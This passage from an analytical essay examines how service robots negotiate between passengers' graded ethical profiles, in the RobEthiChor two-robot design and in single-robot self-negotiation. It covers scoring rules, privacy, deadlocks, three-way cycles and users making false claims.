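|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from Bob's robot | Elderly | 2 − 4 = −2 | Alice's robot rejects it |
| 2, from Alice's robot | Injured | Bob's grades not given | Bob's robot rejects it |
| 3, from Bob's robot | Elderly, boarding emergency | 7 − 4 = 3 | Alice's robot accepts it |

Bob takes the lift, and Alice's robot waits or looks for another lift. Bob's robot disclosed more than it needed to, because his emergency alone would have scored 5 against Alice's 4. If it had started with the emergency, it could have kept his age private.

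Alice waits because of her own grades, and Bob's opinion of her injury doesn't affect her robot's decision to give way. This is a merit of the design, because the decision rests on the preferences of the person who gives something up. The robots also never compare Alice's grades with Bob's, so unlike a central arbiter that adds up people's scores, they don't have to assume that her 5 means as much as his.

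### What the exchange of offers adds

Autili and colleagues point out that earlier programs that negotiated over privacy exchanged users' data for money. The two robots at the lift have nothing to exchange. Alice's robot can't agree to wait in return for priority at the next lift, and each new offer only discloses another fact about a passenger.

If every grade counts in an offer's favour, as in the worked examples, disclosing another condition can never lower the offer's total. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether each robot would give way once it knew all of the other passenger's conditions.

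| | Bob's robot would give way | Bob's robot would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's robot would give way** | Whoever's robot persuades the other first wins | Bob goes first |
| **Alice's robot would not** | Alice goes first | No agreement |

A central server with both profiles and both lists of conditions could find the right cell with two comparisons. The exchange of offers affects the winner only in the top left cell, where both passengers are willing to let the other go first and the lift goes to the one whose robot sends the first offer. Suppose Alice grades elderly people at 5 and injured people at 2, Bob does the opposite, and neither has any other condition. If Bob's robot sends the first offer, Alice's robot accepts it and Bob goes first, and the reverse happens if Alice's robot starts.

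Negotiation is therefore useful here mainly for privacy. Neither robot has to hand over its passenger's profile, and one may give way before the other has disclosed everything.

### Ten invented passengers

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled research robots. They invented 10 people and wrote a profile and a list of conditions for each, drawing on 17 dispositions and 27 conditions. Their article also mentions 12 dispositions, which seems to be left over from an earlier version. For each of the 45 possible pairs of people, the robots negotiated four times over an airport lift and four times over a narrow hospital corridor.

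| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 140 of 180 runs (77.8%) | 132 of 180 runs (73.3%) |
| No agreement | 40 runs | 48 runs |

A negotiation took 0.672 seconds on average and never much more than a second, which is short enough for people waiting at a lift.

Each pair got the same result in all four runs in a given setting, regardless of which robot started. The repetitions show that the program is consistent, but they add no evidence about how often people would agree. The only evidence of that is the number of pairs that agreed, which was 35 of 45 at the airport and 33 of 45 at the hospital.

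For 16 pairs, the result at the airport differed from the result at the hospital. One pair, also called Alice and Bob, reached no agreement at the airport, so their details must differ from those in the main example. At the hospital, Bob's robot gave way because his profile favoured people who were injured or had medical needs. The system can therefore represent people whose priorities depend on where they are. But the researchers made up the grades for both settings, so the 16 pairs don't show how often real people's priorities change.

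All the results matched the expected answers, which one researcher had worked out by hand from the profiles and conditions and a second had checked independently. Since the program used the same profiles and conditions, the match shows that it follows its scoring rule correctly, but not that the right person went first. Memon and colleagues add that the results fit their descriptions of the invented people, but they wrote those descriptions too. They had no profiles from real users and plan to study whether people accept the system.

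The researchers didn't compare RobEthiChor with any other method because they knew of no other system that negotiates over users' ethical profiles. They could still have compared it with first come, first served. If both people are equally likely to arrive first, a queue picks the same winner as the negotiation in half of the cases that end in agreement. The 45 pairs in two settings make 90 cases, of which 68 ended in agreement, so negotiating would change who goes first in about 34 of the 90 cases (38%). A study with real passengers could focus on these cases and test which order people find fairer.

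### When neither robot gives way

About a quarter of the runs (88 of 360) ended without agreement. When this happens, the robots need a fallback rule. Memon and colleagues say that this rule should come from hard ethics and give first come, first served as an example, although the law rarely requires people waiting for a lift to follow it. The robots recorded the outcome, time and number of rounds of each negotiation, so the results don't show who went first after a negotiation failed.

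The scoring rule itself causes some failures. A robot gives way only if the other person's total is strictly higher, so a tie goes to the fallback rule. Two passengers with the same conditions always tie, whatever their grades, because each profile gives both of them the same total. If both are late for a flight and have no other conditions, their robots can't agree, even if one has 5 minutes left and the other has 20. The two emergencies in the hospital car park would also add equally to both totals, so the parking space would depend on the passengers' other conditions or on the fallback rule.

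Memon and colleagues acknowledge that grading only from 1 to 5 may have made agreement rarer, because it keeps the totals close together. A finer scale could separate some of these totals, but it wouldn't help two people with identical conditions. Distinguishing between them would require conditions that come in degrees, such as minutes until departure.

A passenger whose grades favour her own conditions will seldom give way, whether or not she graded honestly. Someone with a more urgent need may then have to wait only because she arrived second. The robot's ordinary controller can override the negotiation in an emergency, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency.

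### Private profiles and disclosed conditions

The robots never exchange profiles, and they delete the offers they received once the negotiation is over. The conditions in those offers can be sensitive too, and an injury or a need for oxygen counts as health data under the GDPR. Passengers can withhold any condition, but the other robot can't take a withheld condition into account, so someone who keeps an illness private may have to wait longer.

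The robots disclose the most information when their negotiation fails. A failed negotiation ends only when neither robot has any more conditions to disclose, and the robot that runs out first sends empty offers until the other finishes. By then, each robot has received everything the other robot's passenger was willing to disclose. If the fallback rule is first come, first served, none of this information affects who goes first.

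Successful negotiations can also disclose a lot. The runs in the experiment took 4 to 9 rounds. Given how the researchers counted rounds, at least one robot in every run must have disclosed three or more conditions, and none of the invented people had more than eight.

The replies also reveal information about the profiles. Alice's robot rejected an offer based on Bob's age but accepted one based on his age and his emergency. Bob's robot could infer that, by Alice's grades, her own claim is at least as strong as one based on his age alone, but weaker than one based on both his age and his emergency.

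Memon and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let two computers calculate a joint result without sharing their data. These methods would suit RobEthiChor well, because the result depends on little more than two comparisons. The robots could then determine which goes first without disclosing any conditions, and wouldn't need to exchange offers one condition at a time.

### Two negotiators on one computer

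To test the system with longer profiles, Memon and colleagues generated random users and had them negotiate in pairs. The negotiating software ran on the robots themselves in some runs and on a single external computer in others. The table gives some of the average times in seconds.

| Dispositions in each profile | Conditions that apply to each user | On the robots | On the external computer |
|---|---|---|---|
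| 25 | About 6 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 25 | 2.96 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.74 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 11.5 | 6.25 |

The second and third rows show that the length of the profile hardly matters. The time depends on the number of conditions, because more conditions usually mean more rounds of messages. The external computer took about half as long as the robots. (The overall averages in the article, 2.15 seconds on the robots and 1.70 on the computer, suggest a smaller difference, but the article's own detailed figures for the robots average 3.4 seconds.)

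Saving a third of a second makes no practical difference at a lift, but the result limits the case against central computing. A system can be central because one machine does the calculations or because one standard decides for everyone. Here, one machine did the calculations, but each side still used its own user's grades. The objection that central arbiters impose the same ranking on everybody therefore does not apply to this computer.

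Other objections to central servers still apply. The external computer processes both users' profiles, so anyone who breaks into it could read them. If it fails, neither robot can negotiate. The software stops waiting for a reply after a set time, and the robots would then presumably use the fallback rule. The laboratory's wireless network was also fast and steady, with an average round trip of 2.8 milliseconds, and the network in a crowded airport might not match that.

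### A third passenger

RobEthiChor handles only two robots at a time. Memon and colleagues plan to remove this limit, but letting three robots negotiate in pairs would not be enough. Suppose Carol arrives at the lift with a small child, each passenger has only one condition, and their grades are as follows.

| Passenger | Grade for injured people | Grade for elderly people | Grade for people with a small child |
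|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who is injured | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Bob, who is elderly | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Carol, who has a small child | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alice's robot gives way to Bob's, Bob's gives way to Carol's, and Carol's gives way to Alice's. All three negotiations end in agreement, but together they don't determine who goes first. Majority votes can produce the same kind of circle. If the negotiations were held one after another, their order would again determine the winner.

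Reichert and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RobEthiChor, say that one of that system's weaknesses is its restriction to pairs. In their own design, a single robot conducts the negotiation for all its users.

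## One robot that negotiates on behalf of both users

Another person may stop a robot that is already working for someone and ask for its help, and there may be no second robot to negotiate for the newcomer. Reichert and colleagues have the robot conduct both sides of the negotiation, which they call *self-negotiation*.

They justify the design by saying that static rules and centralised arbitration do not support autonomous, ethics-based conflict resolution. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Winfield's rescue robot applied an ethical rule with no outside arbiter, and Dudek's harmoniser decides inside each robot whether to interrupt a task. The claim is more plausible if "ethics-based" means based on the moral preferences of the people involved, because neither system had information about those preferences.

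### What changes with a single robot

In self-negotiation, one robot holds both users' profiles and conditions. It keeps RobEthiChor's profiles, alternating offers and scoring rule, but RobEthiChor uses two robots that exchange offers. The single robot makes an offer on behalf of one user, scores it with the other user's grades, and then swaps the two roles. The robot always makes the first offer for the user who interrupted. If that user wins, the robot drops its current goal and pursues the new one; otherwise it continues with its current goal.

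The robot keeps each user's data in a separate software component. It starts the second component when somebody interrupts. After the negotiation, it shuts down the loser's component, which deletes the loser's data. It keeps the winner's data until it has finished the job.

The user who loses the negotiation may therefore face more than a delay. Reichert and colleagues treat the losing request as rejected, and suggest that in future another robot in a fleet could take it over. Dudek's TIAGo, by contrast, stored John's position and came back to finish guiding him. A passenger who would gladly let an elderly person go first may not want to be left halfway to her gate, but her profile has only one grade for both situations. Reichert and colleagues also assume that the robot can interrupt any task, but acknowledge that a real robot would have to check whether stopping is safe.

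### Bob interrupts Alice

In the paper's example, the robot is serving Alice, who is in a hurry and has a small child with her, when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts.

| Offer | Condition offered | Whose grades count | Score of the offer | Score of that user's own conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for Bob | Elderly | Alice's | 2 | 7 | Rejected |
| 2, for Alice | Small child | Bob's | 5 | 4 | Accepted |

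The robot continues with Alice. The grades in her own profile put her child before her hurry, so the robot argues from her child first. That argument persuades Bob's side, so the robot never has to use her hurry.

Alice and Bob have different priorities, but both sets of grades put Alice's claim ahead of Bob's. Leaving ties aside, self-negotiation settles a conflict on its merits only when both sets of grades agree on who should go first. When they disagree, the fallback rule or the order of the offers decides the outcome.

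Discovering an agreement is still useful, since Alice and Bob may not know that they agree. But a robot that already has both profiles and both lists of conditions could find the agreement with two comparisons, without exchanging offers.

### Ten invented users in a simulator

Reichert and colleagues tested the system on a simulated TIAGo robot that stood in front of two rooms, one for each request, so that its movement showed which user it had chosen to serve. They invented 10 users, each with six dispositions and up to 10 conditions. Each of the 45 possible pairs negotiated twice, with each user interrupting once, for a total of 90 cases.

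The test involved no real users, and all 90 results matched the answers the researchers had worked out by hand. As with RobEthiChor, this shows only that the program follows its scoring rule.

The result for each pair was also the same whichever user interrupted. So when a pair agreed, the winner kept the robot in one case and took it from the other user in the second. If the robot had always finished its current task first, it would have served a different person first in at most 45 of the 90 cases.

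Reichert and colleagues made no such comparison, on the grounds that no other system negotiates between users' ethical profiles inside one robot. But other systems have the same purpose. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes an assistive robot that has to reconcile, for example, a caregiver who wants a patient to exercise more and a patient who refuses. The robot represents each person's preferences and reasons, and its own observations, as arguments. Each argument has a starting weight, and the robot bases its decision on how strong the arguments are after accounting for their effects on one another. Civit and others have tried this in a use case where a robot assesses frailty in older people. Giving both systems the same conflicts would show how often they choose differently, and users could then judge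 those cases.

The simulated robot took about 1.0 second to negotiate in the smallest tests, where users had 10 dispositions and a tenth of the conditions applied, and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds in the largest, where they had 100 dispositions and every condition applied. A few runs took longer. Starting the second user's software took about 1 second of each negotiation.

Reichert and colleagues conclude that self-negotiation is faster than negotiation between two robots, which is true for the largest profiles. RobEthiChor took more than 6 seconds on average to process these, even on an external computer. With about six conditions per user, however, it needed only 0.67 seconds on the robots, less than self-negotiation takes to start up. The hardware also differed, since the simulation ran on a laptop with a fast processor. Any of the shorter times would be acceptable to someone waiting in a corridor.

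### When each user would let the other go first

With the grades in the paper's example, we can construct a case that Reichert and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose Alice's only condition is that she is elderly and Bob's is that crowds make him anxious.

| | Grade for elderly people (Alice) | Grade for people with crowd anxiety (Bob) | Who comes first by these grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's profile | 2 | 3 | Bob |
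| Bob's profile | 4 | 1 | Alice |

Each side would accept the other's first offer, so the robot always serves the person who interrupts. If the robot is serving Alice and Bob interrupts, it switches to him. If Alice then interrupts Bob, it returns to her. Two considerate people could send the robot back and forth for as long as they both kept asking.

None of the 45 test pairs behaved like this, since the result never depended on who interrupted. It would be fairly common if grades were random. Suppose two users have one condition each, and each user grades both conditions at random from 1 to 5. Each has a 40% chance of grading the other person's condition higher than their own, so the chance that both do is

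$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16,$$

or about 7 pairs in 45. The share would be lower if one user had more conditions than the other, because both profiles would then tend to favour that user. The researchers may also have written users who care most about problems like their own. Real profiles would show how often mutual yielding happens.

The problem is easy to fix once noticed. The robot could check both profiles first and, if each user would give way, stay with the person it is already serving. It could also compare how strongly each profile favours the other person. Bob's grades favour Alice by 3 points and Alice's favour Bob by 1, so Alice would be served regardless of who interrupted. But this treats a point from Alice as equal to a point from Bob, an assumption the negotiation otherwise avoids.

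Reichert and colleagues suggest that a user who is unwilling to be interrupted, perhaps because her task is nearly done, could have a small advantage over the newcomer. They propose this for a different reason, but it would also help here. If the newcomer had to win by more than 1 point, Bob could not take the robot from Alice, because 3 is not more than 2 + 1. Alice could still take it from Bob, because 4 is more than 1 + 1. The robot would then serve Alice in either case and stop going back and forth. With wider gaps in the grades, an advantage of 1 point would not be enough. All of these repairs are fixed rules that designers would have to choose before the robot met either user.

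### Adding up the grades

The same profile shows a second problem, which again is not in the paper. Alice gives a health condition a grade of 5. Suppose that is her only condition, and the person who interrupts her is elderly, disabled and anxious in crowds. By her grades, the newcomer's claim is worth

$$2 + 2 + 3 = 7,$$

so the robot leaves her, although she considers each of those three conditions much less important than a health condition.

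This may be the right decision, because three burdens together can be worse than one. But Alice graded each condition separately and never said that they were worse together. The robot added up her grades, which may be a mistake, especially when conditions overlap. For example, an elderly man who can't stand for long would score for his age and again for his disability, even if both grades reflect the same difficulty with standing.

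The total also depends on how designers divide up the list. If they replaced "health condition" with "heart condition" and "needs medicine soon", and Alice graded both at 5, a person with both would score 10 instead of 5 without being any more ill. Reichert and colleagues recognise that designers may build their own ethical beliefs into the list of dispositions, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users. Such a group could add missing conditions and remove obvious duplicates, but it would still have to decide how finely to divide illness compared with, say, travelling with a child.

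Another difficulty is that people may intend their grades only as a ranking. Alice may mean only that a health condition matters most, then crowd anxiety, then age and disability equally. The numbers 9, 3, 2 and 2 express that ranking as well as 5, 3, 2 and 2, but with a 9 the health condition would win by 9 to 7. Civit criticises robots that merge complicated human values into a single number, and has worked with others on functions that convert a user's ranking into weights for arguments. Such functions make the conversion explicit, but somebody still has to choose how far apart the weights should be.

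Comparing only the highest grade on each side would avoid adding grades together. Alice's health condition would then beat the newcomer's strongest claim by 5 to 3. The result in the paper's own example would stay the same. By Alice's grades, her two conditions total 7, so the higher one must be at least 4, which beats Bob's 2. By Bob's grades, Alice's child still beats his age by 5 to 4. However, this rule would ignore all but a person's highest-graded problem, and it would produce more ties.

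A better solution may be to show users what their grades imply. After Alice fills in her profile, the app could tell her that she would give up the robot to an elderly, disabled and anxious person even if she were ill, and ask whether she wants that. Civit plans a similar feature, with the robot warning a user how a change would affect its future decisions and waiting for confirmation. Six dispositions allow 63 combinations of one or more conditions, so the app could ask about only a few, but it could choose those where several low grades outweigh a high one.

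### Conditions nobody can check

Users also have a reason to lie about their conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob are both elderly and have no other conditions. Their claims tie in both profiles, so neither side gives way, and Alice keeps the robot because she asked first.

Now suppose Bob falsely adds that he has crowd anxiety. His conditions total 4 + 1 = 5 by his own grades, so his side refuses Alice's claim of 4. His second offer includes both his age and the anxiety. It scores 2 + 3 = 5 by Alice's grades, against her 2, so her side gives way. Bob has taken the robot from her with one false entry, which the robot can't check.

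Reichert and colleagues rely on two safeguards. Users choose from a predefined list, so Bob can't invent a condition, and the system verifies emergencies where possible. For instance, an airport robot could check a claim about a missed flight against the airline's boarding times. Neither safeguard would stop Bob here, because crowd anxiety is on the list and isn't an emergency. The airport could ask for medical evidence, but honest passengers would then have to prove a disability or illness to get help.

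As in RobEthiChor, a user's grade for a condition applies to everyone who has it. Bob therefore gains more from pretending to be anxious when the other user is more sympathetic to anxious people.

For future work, Reichert and colleagues suggest treating claims that nobody can verify as uncertain. The robot might, for example, assume that half of all claims of crowd anxiety are true and therefore halve the grade. Bob's false claim would still succeed, with 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 against Alice's 2. But an honest user whose only condition was crowd anxiety would lose to Alice, because their score would drop from 3 to 1.5.

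They also mention adjusting how far the robot trusts each user. The robot would presumably need to remember users' past claims to do this, which conflicts with deleting their data after every job. A hospital could keep a record of patients' claims with their consent, but most passengers would use an airport's robot too rarely for it to learn whom to trust.

### More than two users

In their abstract, Reichert and colleagues list support for negotiation among more than two users as a result, but they tested only pairs. They explain in their discussion that the robot could run several two-person negotiations and combine the results using a policy that still has to be designed. Autili and colleagues also list negotiation among many parties as an open challenge.

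The difficulty with more than two users is the policy, because pairwise results can form a cycle, as majority votes can, in which A prevails over B, B over C, and C over A. Speed is probably not an obstacle. Ten users would need 45 negotiations, but most of the second that each test took was spent starting software, which the robot would need to do only once for each user.

Reichert and colleagues point to a further problem that arises when several people interrupt and agree that one of them should go first, but the user being served disagrees. Suppose three patients agree that the robot should help the one who needs the toilet, while a fourth wants it to carry on reading to him. Following the majority would take the robot from him without his agreement, and the two-person version is appealing because people give way only by their own standards. Requiring his agreement would let one stubborn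 user keep the robot from everyone else. Most people would want the robot to go to the patient who needs the toilet, but the hospital would then need a rule that can override a user's preferences in matters less serious than an emergency.

### An arbiter with a fallback rule

Self-negotiation needs no outside coordinator, but the robot is itself a central arbiter because it receives both requests, holds both users' data and decides between them. Reichert and colleagues call this arbitration.

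Like Dudek's harmoniser, this arbiter works inside one robot and has no information about the rest of the building, so it may take help away from Alice while another robot nearby is idle. The fleet that Reichert and colleagues have in mind would solve this problem, but it would need a policy for choosing which robot takes over a request, for example based on distance, which a scheduler could apply.

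Using a single robot has mixed effects on privacy. The two robots in RobEthiChor had to exchange users' conditions, but a single robot can hold both users' profiles and conditions without revealing either user's data to the other. However, anyone who broke into the robot during a negotiation would find both users' complete data. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and deleting the data afterwards limits how long it lasts.

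Negotiation also differs less from fixed rules than it first appears, because when neither side gives way, the robot falls back on first come, first served, which here means staying with its current user. Reichert and colleagues don't report how many of their 90 cases ended without agreement, but about a quarter of the runs in RobEthiChor's tests did. The users' own preferences can't settle these conflicts, so the people involved may need a third party's help the most. The robot decides by who asked first, even if the newcomer's need is much greater, unless that need counts as an emergency.

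Default profiles could also introduce a fixed ranking. Memon and colleagues allow for systems that come with predefined preferences and default values, which users can adjust, but many visitors won't want to grade a list of dispositions before asking a robot for directions. If Alice and Bob both keep the defaults, their profiles are identical, and the two sides can never disagree about whose claim is stronger. The robot then adds up each person's points, using grades chosen by its designers rather than by either user, and serves whoever has more.
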